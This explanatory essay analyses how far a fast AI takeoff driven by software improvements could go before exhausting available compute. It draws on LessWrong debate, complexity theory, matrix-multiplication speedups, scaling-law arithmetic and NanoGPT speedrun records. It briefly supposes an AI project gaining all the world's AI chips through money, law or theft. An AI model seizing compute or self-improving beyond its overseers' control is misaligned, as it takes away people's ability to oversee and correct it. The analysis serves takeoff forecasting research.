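# How far a fast intelligence takeoff could run before it exhausts the available compute

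## The question and the terms needed to ask it

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. People who expect a fast takeoff, one that lasts months or less, usually argue that an AI as capable as its designers could take over the work of improving AI, and that each improvement would help produce the next. A chip factory takes years to build, so most of the progress in a fast takeoff would have to come from better software on existing chips. The computing power of those chips would limit the process, and it is an open question how far past human ability AI could get before reaching that limit.

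The question came up in roughly this form on LessWrong, a web forum that has hosted much of the debate about AI takeoff. In April 2023 a contributor writing as DragonGod asked whether recursive self-improvement was relevant in the deep learning paradigm. The forum's reference page, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, defines the term as improvement in one's own ability to make improvements. DragonGod thought it was largely not relevant, because extra computation seems to yield less and less additional intelligence and, on this view, no clever algorithm could change that. One commenter asked instead how far an AI could jump past human level before it ran out of the world's compute, using only the improvements it could make very quickly. The commenter added that, over a short run, many one-off savings can help as much as a fundamentally better algorithm, so the jump might be large even if DragonGod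 was right about the algorithms.

### From self-rewriting programs to trained successors

The idea they were both arguing about goes back at least to 1965, when I. J. Good, a mathematician at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good started with a machine already well beyond people and allowed it to improve itself by acquiring new equipment, whereas the LessWrong question starts at human level and holds the equipment nearly constant.

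Later writers pictured the process as a program editing itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed the argument in posts from 2008, imagined a "seed AI" designed to improve itself by reading its own source code, finding the weak parts and rewriting them. The improved program would then do the same, a little better. Yudkowsky expected this loop to "either flatline or blow up", since anything in between would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed and expected many improvements to accumulate slowly.

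Deep learning fits this picture badly. A neural network holds what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that a training process adjusts little by little against data. Nobody writes the weights, and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads code, so an AI that inspected its own weights would not find tidy modules to rewrite. LessWrong's page lists neural networks among the designs that would have a harder time improving themselves. (Good, as it happens, expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry and to learn by reinforcement, as a child does.)

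But people do write the code around the weights. This code lays out the network, trains it, gathers and filters the data, and runs the finished model. An AI could improve all of it, as human engineers do. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) counts everything in AI development except the chips as software. That includes training algorithms, adjustments after the main training run, synthetic data (text that models produce for other models to learn from) and methods that let a model spend more computation on an answer. The AI would use the better software to train a successor, which would then take over the research. The improvement would therefore happen across a series of systems, each of which has to be trained.

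Forethought estimated that training a new leading model takes about three months, and that fine-tuning, a short further round of training on an existing model, takes much less. Training therefore sets a minimum generation time, the time an AI takes to produce a better AI. This minimum would not have applied to a self-rewriting program. Some gains require no training. If engineers find a way to run the present model with half the operations, they can run twice as many copies of it as soon as the new code works.

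A partial version of the loop already operates, with people still in it. A chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. Coding agents are programs that write and test software with little supervision. Spending measures how much researchers use these agents, but research may not have sped up in proportion.

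### Compute, efficiency and effective compute

Compute is the computing capacity available for AI. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. Capacity is a rate, in FLOP per second, and the work done over a period is a total, in FLOP. For example, a cluster might have 10,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the speed of a leading AI chip of 2023. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so they complete only a share of their rated work. This share is called utilization. At 40% utilization, the cluster does 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP in a day.

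By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) of data. Running it takes about two operations per weight for every token it reads or writes. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which would take the cluster above 17 days. The finished model needs only 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. At the same utilization (running a model usually achieves less), the cluster could then run two million copies, each producing ten tokens a second. Hardware that can train a human-level AI in a few weeks can thus run a very large number of copies of it. Developers can use a gain in training efficiency to make a better model, and a gain in running efficiency to run more copies or faster ones.

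The numbers in this subject are so large that people measure them in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of 10, and 3 OOMs is a factor of 1,000. When gains multiply, their OOMs add, so 10 times the chips with 100 times the efficiency is a gain of 1 + 2 = 3 OOMs.

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If new software needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a level that required 10²⁵ FLOP with the old software, efficiency has risen tenfold. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls such a factor a compute multiplier. In his example, quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Steven Byrnes, 2026), a multiplier of two lets a company reach 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million.

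The improvement in Amodei's example halves the compute needed at both the small and the large budget. It is a constant-factor gain, which divides the compute needed by the same number at every scale. An asymptotic improvement changes how the compute needed grows with scale. Suppose an old method takes n² steps on a problem of size n and a new one takes n steps. The new method takes 10 times fewer steps at size 10 and 1,000 times fewer at size 1,000, and its advantage keeps growing with n. The power of n is called the scaling exponent, which here is 2 for the old method and 1 for the new.

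Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a fixed baseline. A developer with 10²⁵ FLOP and software ten times as efficient as the baseline has 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, so it can train a model that would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP with the baseline software. According to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, the effective compute used in AI development has grown about tenfold a year, so three orders of magnitude (OOMs) corresponds to three years of progress at the recent rate. If software improvements added 3 OOMs in three months, progress would be twelve times as fast.

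Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two weaknesses in this measure. First, multiplying hardware by a single efficiency figure makes sense only if new software saves the same factor at every scale, and some improvements save more at larger scales. The second weakness involves distillation, in which a small model learns by imitating a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT for about 3% of the training compute. This apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency leaves out the compute needed to train BERT first. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing ability, but it does not let a developer reach a higher level than before with the same compute, which a takeoff would require.

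Savings on different tasks also do not multiply. If one software advance lets translation run on ten times less compute, and a later one does the same for chess, neither task runs on a hundred times less. A long record of efficiency gains can therefore overstate how much AI software has improved at any one task.

### What it means to exhaust compute

Chips are reusable, so one that works on AI research today can do the same tomorrow, but an idle hour can't be recovered. Compute is exhausted when all the available chips are running the best software that the AI can reach. At that point, the AI can't get more out of the hardware by using more of the existing chips or rewriting the code.

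How far off that state is depends on which chips count as available. They might be the chips one company owns, the chips it could rent, or all the AI chips in the world, which is what the LessWrong commenter had in mind. If a company held 5% of the world's AI chips, gaining access to all of them would give it twenty times the capacity, or 1.3 OOMs. Gaining that access would depend more on money, law or theft than on research.

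Some software gains have fixed limits. Byrnes points out that a large share of engineering work goes into fitting a model to particular hardware, and that these gains must eventually stop because utilization cannot exceed 100%. The cluster at 40% utilization can improve by at most a factor of 2.5 this way. Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, cannot go below one bit per weight. Better learning methods and better data have no such obvious limit. Headroom is how many times more efficient AI software could still become, through all of these improvements together, before it reaches its effective limits.

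"The best software that the AI can reach" changes as the AI improves. The commenter's wording covers improvements that an AI could make quickly at its current level of intelligence. A more capable successor would find improvements that its predecessor missed, so the supply grows until the headroom is gone. A sprint, meaning a run of quick improvements on fixed hardware, can stop well before then if the next gain becomes too hard to find in the time available. Progress can continue after the headroom is exhausted because new chips keep arriving, and an AI that had by then learned to produce hardware very quickly might hardly pause.

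### The quantities that decide the answer

The growth in effective compute over a sprint is the growth in the number of chips in use multiplied by the growth in software efficiency. If an AI project went from a tenth of the usable chips to all of them, and made its software a thousand times more efficient, it would gain 1 + 3 = 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute.

The project's supply of chips depends on how many exist when the sprint begins and what share of them it can use. The project must divide these chips among training the successors, running the copies that do the research, and running the experiments that test the copies' ideas.

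The software factor depends on the gains within reach, meaning those that the AI can find and apply in the months it has, and it can never exceed the headroom. If software could become only a hundred times more efficient, a sprint could not exceed 2 OOMs, however much research talent went into it. With room for a billionfold improvement, the AI would probably run out of time before reaching the limit.

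How much progress is possible in a given time depends on how long the loop takes to produce each generation. At three months per generation, a year holds four generations, and each would have to multiply efficiency by about 5.6 to reach a thousandfold gain. At one month per generation, there would be twelve, and each would need a factor of about 1.8. Whether later generations can sustain these gains depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In Epoch AI's simple cases, r is 1 if doubling the effort doubles efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency. Once AI does the research, better software means more research effort, so each doubling comes sooner than the last if r is above 1. If r is below 1, the doublings come further apart, and progress may stall with most of the headroom unused.

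Effective compute is an input and the question is about ability, so the last term needed is how much ability each increase in effective compute produces. In Amodei's illustration, a tenfold larger budget raises the score on the coding task from 40% to 60%. Good was far more optimistic. He thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intellect at all, they could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost, though his paper gives no calculation for this. A doubling is 0.3 OOMs. If Good was right, almost any takeoff would run long enough to reach ultraintelligence, and the limits on chips and software would hardly matter. If each clear step beyond human ability instead takes ten or a hundred times as much effective compute, those limits determine how far the takeoff goes.

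## How constant-factor gains can match a better scaling law over a short range

### The objection from complexity

DragonGod argued against a fast takeoff using complexity theory, which studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For most problems, the computation grows faster than the size. If a problem of size n takes n² steps, a computer with ten times the compute can handle problems only about 3.2 times as large, or about 2.2 times as large if it takes n³ steps. DragonGod treated intelligence as roughly the ability to solve problems, and concluded that it must also grow more slowly than compute, with each further unit of compute adding less intelligence than the last.

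A better algorithm cannot always avoid this, because some costs are proven minimums. Any program that sorts a list of n items by comparing pairs needs about n log n comparisons in the worst case. DragonGod suspected that similar limits apply to thinking in general, and that an AI could not escape them by redesigning itself. Real problems are often easier than their theoretical versions, because an approximate answer is enough or the hardest cases seldom come up, but DragonGod doubted that this often reduces the cost to something proportional to the problem's size.

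DragonGod claimed that an AI's climb from human level to far beyond it would be slow unless the AI could add compute very quickly. DragonGod did not claim that intelligence has a ceiling, and none of this implies one.

The commenter who asked how far AI could jump past human level granted all this but replied that over a brief run "a hoard of handmade constants can look as good as asymptotic improvement". If constant-factor gains match a better scaling law throughout the takeoff, then even a proof that no better law exists would not usefully limit how far the takeoff could go.

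### At a fixed size, every speed-up is a number

Suppose the old method for some problem takes n³ steps and a new one takes n². At n = 1,000, the new method is 1,000 times faster. A programmer who kept the old method but made each step run 1,000 times faster would match the new method at that size. At n = 2,000, the new method is 2,000 times faster than the old one, so it is twice as fast as the programmer's version. At n = 500, the programmer's version is twice as fast.

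If a new method lowers the exponent by k, its advantage grows by a factor of R^k when the problem grows by a factor of R. A constant-factor gain that is R^k times the method's initial advantage therefore at least matches it over the whole range. When either R or k is small, R^k is modest, and a programmer may be able to make up the difference with ordinary optimizations.

Ordinary efficiency gains accumulate quickly because they multiply. Gains of 2x, 1.5x and 1.3x together make 3.9x. Twenty gains of 1.3x, none of them a breakthrough, make about 190x, or 2.3 OOMs. They multiply this way only if each gain applies to all the remaining compute. If engineers double the speed of a step that takes 30% of a program's running time, the program runs only 1.18 times faster, and removing the step altogether would make it only 1.43 times faster. To get twenty gains of 1.3x, they need improvements that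 speed up the whole program, or they must keep turning to whichever step now takes the most time.

Reducing the compute needed to run a model only lets a project run more copies of it, so the scaling exponent doesn't matter. If the project instead uses compute saved in training to build a bigger model, it moves along the scaling curve, and a better exponent starts to help.

### Sixty thousand times faster with the same method

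Matrix multiplication is a good test case because it accounts for most of the arithmetic in training and running neural networks. A matrix is a table of numbers. To find one entry in the product of two n by n matrices, the textbook method multiplies each number in a row of the first matrix by the matching number in a column of the second, then adds the results. Each entry takes n multiplications and the product has n² entries, so the method takes n³ multiplications in total. For n = 4,096, that is about 69 billion. In the lecture slides of FastCode's *mxm demo*, a simple Python program takes 21,042 seconds (about six hours) to do this.

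Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's plenty of room at the Top*, used a program of this kind to show how much speed programmers leave unused. According to Mytton's *Paper notes*, translating it from Python into C, a language that a compiler turns into machine instructions in advance, made it 47 times faster. Further rewriting split the loops across the processor's cores, used vector instructions, which do several multiplications at once, and added instructions specific to Intel's chips. The final version still used the cubic method but ran 62,806 times as fast as the Python original, a gain that would cut a six-hour run to a third of a second.

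In 1969, Volker Strassen found a matrix multiplication method with a better exponent. When each matrix is cut into four blocks, the textbook method needs eight block multiplications, while Strassen's needs seven and some extra additions. The same method works on each of the smaller multiplications, so every further halving of the blocks saves another factor of 8/7. Since 4,096 is 2¹², a matrix with 4,096 rows can be halved twelve times, which saves at most a factor of (8/7)¹², or about 5. To save as much as the tuned code did, Strassen's method would need about 83 halvings, and therefore matrices with about 10²⁵ rows.

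The extra additions make the real saving smaller still. In the timings from *A Modified Strassen Algorithm to Accelerate Numpy Large Matrix Multiplication*, doubling the matrix size multiplied the running time by about seven for Strassen's method and eight for the standard one, as the theory predicts. But Strassen's method would become faster than a plain version of the standard one only at around 4,096 rows, and it would need larger matrices to match the speed of NumPy, a Python library with fast compiled code. More careful implementations of Strassen's method can beat tuned library code at moderate sizes.

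Later researchers found lower exponents, which Bill Gasarch lists in *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The table shows how much computation each could save at 4,096 rows if the method had no extra overhead.

| Method | Exponent | Saving at 4,096 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 5 times |
| Best known in 1990 | 2.376 | 180 times |
| Best known in 2024 | 2.3713 | 187 times |
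| Best known since October 2026 | 2.25 | 512 times |
| Textbook method, tuned code | 3 | 62,806 times (measured against Python) |

Progress between 1990 and 2024 raised the possible saving at this size only from a factor of 180 to a factor of 187. Even that saving is theoretical, because the methods with the lowest exponents have enormous overheads. Computer scientists call an algorithm "galactic" when it beats simpler ones only at sizes that never arise in practice.

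OpenAI proved in November 2026 that 2.25 is the lowest possible exponent for matrix multiplication, a result that Gasarch had not expected anyone to prove (*Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult*, Computational Complexity, 2026). The proof also gives a minimum for each matrix size. Any method built from arithmetic operations needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, according to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). For n = 4,096 this is about 67 million, or 1/1,024 of the textbook number. With such methods, an AI of any intelligence could reduce the multiplications at this size by a factor of at most 1,024, and tuning the code gained about sixty times as much. The proof does not cover methods that work on individual bits. An AI could also accept approximate products, or design networks that need fewer matrix products.

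The 62,806-fold speedup exaggerates what an AI would gain by optimizing its own code, because it was measured from a naive Python program, which is very slow. AI developers already use tuned matrix code, and because utilization has a ceiling, they can gain only a small factor by keeping their chips busier. Leiserson and colleagues expected future gains from software and chip design to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns.

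### The break-even point on a scaling law

For AI training, the relevant exponent is the one in the scaling law. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. Some loss will always remain because text is not fully predictable, and the rest is the reducible loss. Researchers find that the reducible loss falls roughly in proportion to C^−a, where C is training compute. If a is 0.05, ten times the compute lowers the reducible loss by about 11%, and halving that loss takes about a million times the compute. DragonGod cited scaling laws as evidence for diminishing returns, and at that exponent the returns do diminish steeply.

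Suppose that an AI finds a training method with a better exponent, a′, and that the old and new methods do equally well at some starting amount of compute. Set the reducible loss at that point to 1. When compute grows by a factor of R, the loss under the new method is R^−a′. An AI that finds only a constant-factor gain G stays with the old exponent, but it gets the result that G times as much compute would have given, so its loss is (G × R)^−a. The two losses are equal when

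G = R^((a′ − a)/a).

With a = 0.05 and a′ = 0.06, the power in this formula is 0.2, so over a thousandfold range of compute, G is 1,000^0.2, or about 4. Over that range, either a fourfold efficiency gain or the better exponent reduces the reducible loss to 0.66 of its starting value, compared with 0.71 for the old method alone. Two doublings of efficiency, or six gains of 1.3 times each, are enough to match the better exponent.

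The break-even gain rises with the range, from 1.6 for a tenfold range to 16 for a millionfold range and 63 for a billionfold range, so the better exponent helps more over a long enough range. The break-even gain also depends on how much the exponent improves. If an AI raised the exponent from 0.05 to 0.10, the break-even gain would equal the range, so matching that improvement over a thousandfold range would require a thousandfold saving. The commenter's reply is therefore strongest when the exponent improves only modestly.

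With the chips fixed, a project has few ways to increase its physical compute. If it went from 5% of the world's AI chips to all of them, its compute would grow 20-fold, and over that range a constant-factor gain of 1.8 matches an improvement in the scaling exponent from 0.05 to 0.06. But a saving that acts like extra compute also moves the project along the curve, so the range has to be measured in effective compute. If constant-factor gains added 3 OOMs during a sprint, the better exponent would add another 0.6, so a project that never found it would still get 3 of the possible 3.6 OOMs.

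A better exponent can be worth more than this, depending on the scale at which the two methods perform equally well. Researchers test new ideas on small training runs. If the methods tie on a run a thousand times smaller than the largest one, the method with the exponent of 0.06 already gives a fourfold gain at full scale, before the project adds any compute. The better exponent gives no gain during the sprint if the methods would tie only at a scale far beyond the largest run.

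### When cost grows exponentially

The commenter's reply fails for problems where the compute required grows exponentially with size. If compute grows with the cube of the size, a millionfold gain in efficiency multiplies the solvable size by 100. If compute doubles with each unit of size, the same gain adds only about 20 units, since 2²⁰ is about a million. A program that could handle size 50 would reach 70, and one that could handle 1,000 would reach 1,020. No combination of constant-factor improvements will get it from 1,000 to 2,000, because that would take an efficiency gain of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits.

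For such a problem, a method whose running time grows more slowly is far more valuable than a constant-factor gain. Suppose a new algorithm takes 1.307ⁿ steps to solve a problem of size n, where the old one took 2ⁿ. With the same number of steps, it can solve problems about 2.6 times as large. Making the new algorithm a million times faster would add only about 52 to n.

Scaling laws fall between the cubic and exponential cases. With an exponent of 0.05, the compute needed to reach a given reducible loss grows as the 20th power of the inverse of that loss. Under a power law, a constant-factor gain multiplies the result rather than adding to it, but here a millionfold gain only halves the reducible loss. The formula does not show how much that improves a model's abilities, so the improvement could be large or small.

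DragonGod believed that most interesting problems take exponential time. Another participant in the LessWrong exchange answered with 3-SAT, a logic problem that most computer scientists thought was exponentially hard. People are very bad at solving it unaided, but they now solve it far faster with computers and specialized programs. An AI could likewise build tools that let it far exceed human ability, even though the problem would remain just as hard in theory. DragonGod replied that this would still not happen quickly. Nobody in the exchange expected an algorithm that would disprove the assumption that 3-SAT is exponentially hard.

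### What the asymptotic discoveries of 2026 are worth

A 3-SAT problem has n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions. Each condition lists a value for each of three variables, and at least one of the three must have its listed value. The task is to find out whether any assignment of values meets all the conditions, and trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that there is some number c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

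OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the running time as 2^O(n log log n / √log n), where O stands for an unspecified constant, apart from a factor that grows much more slowly. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so it eventually drops below cn for every positive c. Anthropic published its own algorithm at almost the same time. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of it on October 16 with no human input.

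The refutation changes nothing at practical problem sizes. If the unspecified constant were 1, with logarithms to base 2, the running time at a million variables would be about 2^(0.97n), hardly better than trying every assignment. Older methods had already reached about 2^(0.39n). Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own parameters, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that the algorithm tries every assignment below 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. Practical solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, which derives a new condition from each dead end so that the program does not repeat the mistake. Fortnow predicted in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the new algorithm would ever beat this technique.

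The discovery is also consistent with much of DragonGod's broader claim. As Fortnow points out, the algorithm doesn't improve on the best algorithms for the Traveling Salesman problem, which still take roughly 2ⁿ steps. Rewriting a Traveling Salesman problem as 3-SAT adds too many variables for the algorithm to help.

*Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports other asymptotic gains in OpenAI's release of October 6, which contained 722 manuscripts solving 372 open problems. One new algorithm computes the Fourier transform, which separates a signal into its frequencies. The standard fast method takes about n log n steps, and the new one takes very slightly fewer. Another algorithm multiplies two n-bit numbers in about n(log n)^(1−ε) steps, although most experts believed n log n was the minimum. In the first version, ε was 2⁻¹⁸².

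Harvey (2026), who helped create the previous record-holder, called this an enormous improvement in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*. For a mathematician interested in the limit of very large n, any positive ε outweighs every advance since 1971. For a number of 2⁶⁴ bits, though, the new formula would save less than one part in 10⁵⁴, even if the method had no extra overhead. Contributors to an online project soon raised ε to about 0.003, which would save about 1.2% at the same size, as 1337isnot1337 reported in *Conditional κ = 0.00300105 (+4.105e-5 over #4440)*.

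The Fourier transform has more room for improvement, but not much. By November OpenAI had shown that the minimum in the standard theoretical model is roughly N√log N operations for N samples (described in Maier, 2026, *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims, and Says Exactly How Far*). For a billion samples, going from N log N to N√log N reduces the number of operations by a factor of about 5.5 before overheads, which is close to the gain from Strassen's method at 4,096 rows.

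*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes two further results for which an Anthropic model supplied the key idea. The first is a method for the 3SUM problem, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. It takes n^1.9992 steps, where researchers had expected about n² to be necessary. For a list of a billion numbers, the lower exponent saves at most 1.7%. The second method finds the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network in n^2.9995 steps instead of about n³, which saves 0.7% for a million points. At these sizes, making either program 10% faster through ordinary tuning would save users more time than the better exponent does.

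Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *What AI math is like*, judged that most, but not all, of the recent discoveries are galactic, meaning they help only on inputs too large to occur in practice. He examined the multiplication algorithm to see why. It arranges the numbers in a many-dimensional box whose sides each have a different prime length. It then works along many dimensions at once and saves a little effort by handling a great many such calculations together. The saving appears only with many dimensions. The ten smallest primes multiply to 6.5 billion, so a ten-dimensional box already holds at least that many numbers, and each further dimension multiplies the total by a larger prime.

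Complexity theorists ignore constants because they vary from one machine to another and would obscure how the computation required grows with problem size. Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, traces the habit to Jack Edmonds, who in 1965 described his efficient algorithm for a matching problem as "good". Checking every possible matching would also have given the right answer, but the number of matchings grows exponentially. Recht thinks the field has since become absorbed in puzzles about growth rates and forgotten the practical problems that led to them. DragonGod's objection depends on the same theory, so it reveals little about what an AI can gain at the problem sizes it works with.

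Some practical problems are large enough for the exponent to matter. Buterin mentions a rumored attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects many digital signatures, that would take about n^(1/3) steps. Here n is roughly the number of possible keys, often around 2²⁵⁶. The best general attacks take about n^(1/2) steps, or 2¹²⁸. The rumored attack would take about 2⁸⁵, which is about seven trillion times fewer and a far larger gain than tuning code could achieve. Buterin notes that it would still be extremely expensive.

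Impractical algorithms may also contain ideas that lead to practical ones. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for the October results and did not expect anyone to deploy the Fourier algorithm soon, but he was confident that some of the ideas would prove useful once mathematicians understood them. In a fast takeoff, AI systems would work to understand those ideas instead, perhaps much faster. Harvey worked hard on the multiplication paper for two weeks and understood only a small part of it, while Claude Fable 5.1 could read all of it in a few minutes and answer detailed questions about it.

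## Constant-factor gains measured on a fixed training task

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The model has 124 million weights, like the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. Contestants must use eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the model must reach a loss of 3.28 on web text it was not trained on. Because the hardware and the target stay fixed, every second saved comes from software. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, lists the records in order in its code repository, *modded-nanogpt*.

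When the contest began in May 2024, training took 45 minutes. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and reduced the time to 1.43 minutes. That is a 31-fold speedup, or 1.5 orders of magnitude, in under two years.

### Four records and the ideas behind them

The records needed very different amounts of insight, and record 18 needed very little. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, and the contest's code squeezes these scores to keep them within a cap. A contributor lowered the cap from 30 to 15, and training time fell by 4.8%, from 214.2 to 204 seconds, according to the list of records in Brunborg's *N-gram hinted language modeling* (2026).

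Record 46 took more expertise. A contributor increased the batch size (the amount of text the model reads between weight updates) in three stages during training, which saved 2.0%. The work took about 40 hours, many of them spent reading research on batch sizes.

Record 62, Bigram Hash Embedding, saved 5.3%. For each pair of neighboring tokens, the program looks up a learned set of numbers in a table and adds it to the network's calculations at each layer. The network then uses less computation to work out what a common pair of tokens suggests about the next one.

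Record 3 introduced an important new optimizer, Muon. An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. Muon evens out each change so that a few directions don't dominate it. Developers outside the contest have since adopted it, including those of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

Deeper ideas did not reliably save more time. Changing one number at record 18 saved more than twice as much time as 40 hours of work did at record 46. Over the first 77 records, shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times faster. Because gains multiply, deeper ideas account for a further factor of only about 1.5. Claude helped sort the records by depth, and another judge might classify them differently.

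Most of the speedup also came from existing ideas. Ideas taken directly from a paper or software library made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas contributed a further factor of 3.0, and original ideas a factor of 1.6. At record 12, for example, a contributor made training about 30% faster by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released tool for writing fast attention code. (Attention is the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones.) Muon was the only original idea among the first 20 records, but about a third of the later ones were original.

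A frontier AI company already uses most of the published techniques that apply to its models. An AI that took over the company's research would start roughly where the contest stood in 2025, when contestants had already adopted the published techniques that were easy to borrow. The later records are therefore a better guide than the earlier ones to what the AI could find in a research sprint.

Much of the later progress came from changes to the model and its training. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates of the time saved by 16 changes made in 2025. Ten machine-learning ideas saved about 19 seconds in total, and six engineering changes saved about 9. The largest savings, about 4 seconds each, came from varying the batch size and how much earlier text the model can use over the course of training.

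### Fewer operations or busier chips

A program can finish sooner because it does fewer operations or because the chips carry them out faster. In the speedrun, nearly all of the gain up to early 2026 came from doing fewer operations, while faster execution contributed a factor of only about 1.1. These figures rest on AI-assisted estimates of how many operations each record used. Execution speed improved little partly because the contest started from code that people had already tuned carefully for the hardware.

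If the 45-minute starting point is about as efficient as GPT-2's original training in 2019, the contest's gain is equivalent to efficiency improving by a factor of about 1.6 a year for seven years. The contestants made that gain in 22 months, or a factor of about 6.5 a year. They could go so much faster because other researchers had already published many of the methods.

The contest fixes the training text, so this rate leaves out the benefit of better data. A rough allowance for data raises the total gain since 2019 from about 30-fold to about 300-fold, or 2.2 times a year. Part of that benefit comes from knowing how much text to use and avoiding many passes over the same text, rather than from better text.

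Estimates of the total gain since 2019 range from about 75-fold to about 707-fold because they measure different things. The higher estimate is for training time on fixed hardware, so it includes methods that make the same chips work faster, such as 16-bit arithmetic and FlashAttention, which moves less data in and out of memory. Both estimates come with a similar rate of savings in operations, about 1.6 to 1.7 times per year. That rate compounds to roughly 30-fold over seven years, so faster execution would have to supply most of the remaining 20-fold gain in the higher estimate.

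The lower figure is for cost. OpenAI spent an estimated $43,000 to $50,000 on training the largest GPT-2 in 2019, and OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy repeated the job for $672 in 2024. At the upper estimate, the cost fell 74-fold. Cheaper hardware accounts for about a factor of 10. Software accounts for the remaining factor of about 7, because the newer run needed roughly a third as many operations and used the chips more efficiently.

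A fast takeoff on fixed hardware would not benefit from falling hardware prices, and most of the gains from keeping chips busier have already been made. The saving in operations is therefore the best single figure from this record. It comes from a very small model, though, and a project working on a much larger one might save more or less.

### Whether the gains are shrinking

Brunborg's list makes it possible to check whether later records gained less than earlier ones.

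| Records | Training time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 17 | 45 minutes to 214.2 seconds | 12.6 times |
| The next 74 | 214.2 to 67.6 seconds | 3.2 times |
| The next one | 67.6 to 39.9 seconds | 1.7 times |
| Brunborg's, October 2026 | 39.9 to 6.7 seconds | 6.0 times |

The gains shrank sharply once contributors had used up the well-known techniques, then leveled off. Over a run of 70 records, the training time fell from 180.8 seconds to 67.6. The median saving per record was 1.1% in the first half of that run and 1.0% in the second.

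The effort behind each 1% improvement also seems to have held steady after January 2025, at about 16 hours of work, or $2,500 at $150 an hour, while the training time halved. Earlier improvements took only about $200 worth of labor per 1%, because other people had already done the research. All the work up to April 2026 came to about 1,650 hours, less than one person works in a year.

These are rough estimates, based on interviews with two of the most active contributors and on a language model's guesses about how long each code change took. They leave out about 500 hours that one of the two contributors spent thinking about and discussing ideas. Both said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Their personal tools and intuition improved with practice, but good ideas became harder to find, and the two effects roughly canceled out.

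The last two records together made training ten times faster, about three times the combined gain from the 74 small records before them. The first of the two combined many changes, including 8-bit arithmetic and a table of 84.6 million rows for looking up short sequences of tokens.

The second was Brunborg's own. The processors that feed data to the AI chips had been mostly idle, so Brunborg used them to build a table of which tokens follow each n-gram, or sequence of n tokens, in the training data. During training, the program gives the model the most common continuations as hints, and the model learns how much weight to give them. The table covers 37 billion tokens, much more text than the model processes during training. Without hints, models are bad at predicting rare passages, such as a quotation from *Moby-Dick*, because they learn little from text they have seen only a few times.

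A sixfold gain would have been hard to predict from a steady run of 1% gains. Estimating how far a sprint could go by extrapolating from the average record would have missed most of the progress made in 2026. But Brunborg's record also changed what the model has to learn. Part of its gain comes from giving the model access to more text, which would be harder for a developer that already trains on most of the useful text it can find.

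### Tricks that work only on small models

Some of the improvements depend on the contest's rules. In one record, the code stopped the model from giving any probability to impossible continuations when its loss was measured, which saved 0.4%. In another, contributors saved 0.6% by adjusting a limit to match the lengths of documents in the contest's text. Neither change would help a developer much in training a different model. Other tricks involve settings, such as the learning rate at each stage, that suit one size of model and need retuning at another. Jordan has said some of the contest's methods will probably not work at larger scale.

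Most of the earlier gains carry over to somewhat larger models. In the contest's second track, which uses a model of 350 million weights, contributors obtained similar gains by scaling up the methods from the first track. Gains in tests with 1.5 billion weights were only slightly smaller. The methods therefore behave much like constant-factor gains over a roughly twelvefold range of model size, and none of them clearly saves more as models grow.

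The largest models today are much further away than that. Muon worked on them too, but Brunborg's hints would probably help a large model less. Most of their benefit comes from ordinary short phrases, which appear so often in training that a large model can learn them without the hints. The hints might still help with rare facts.

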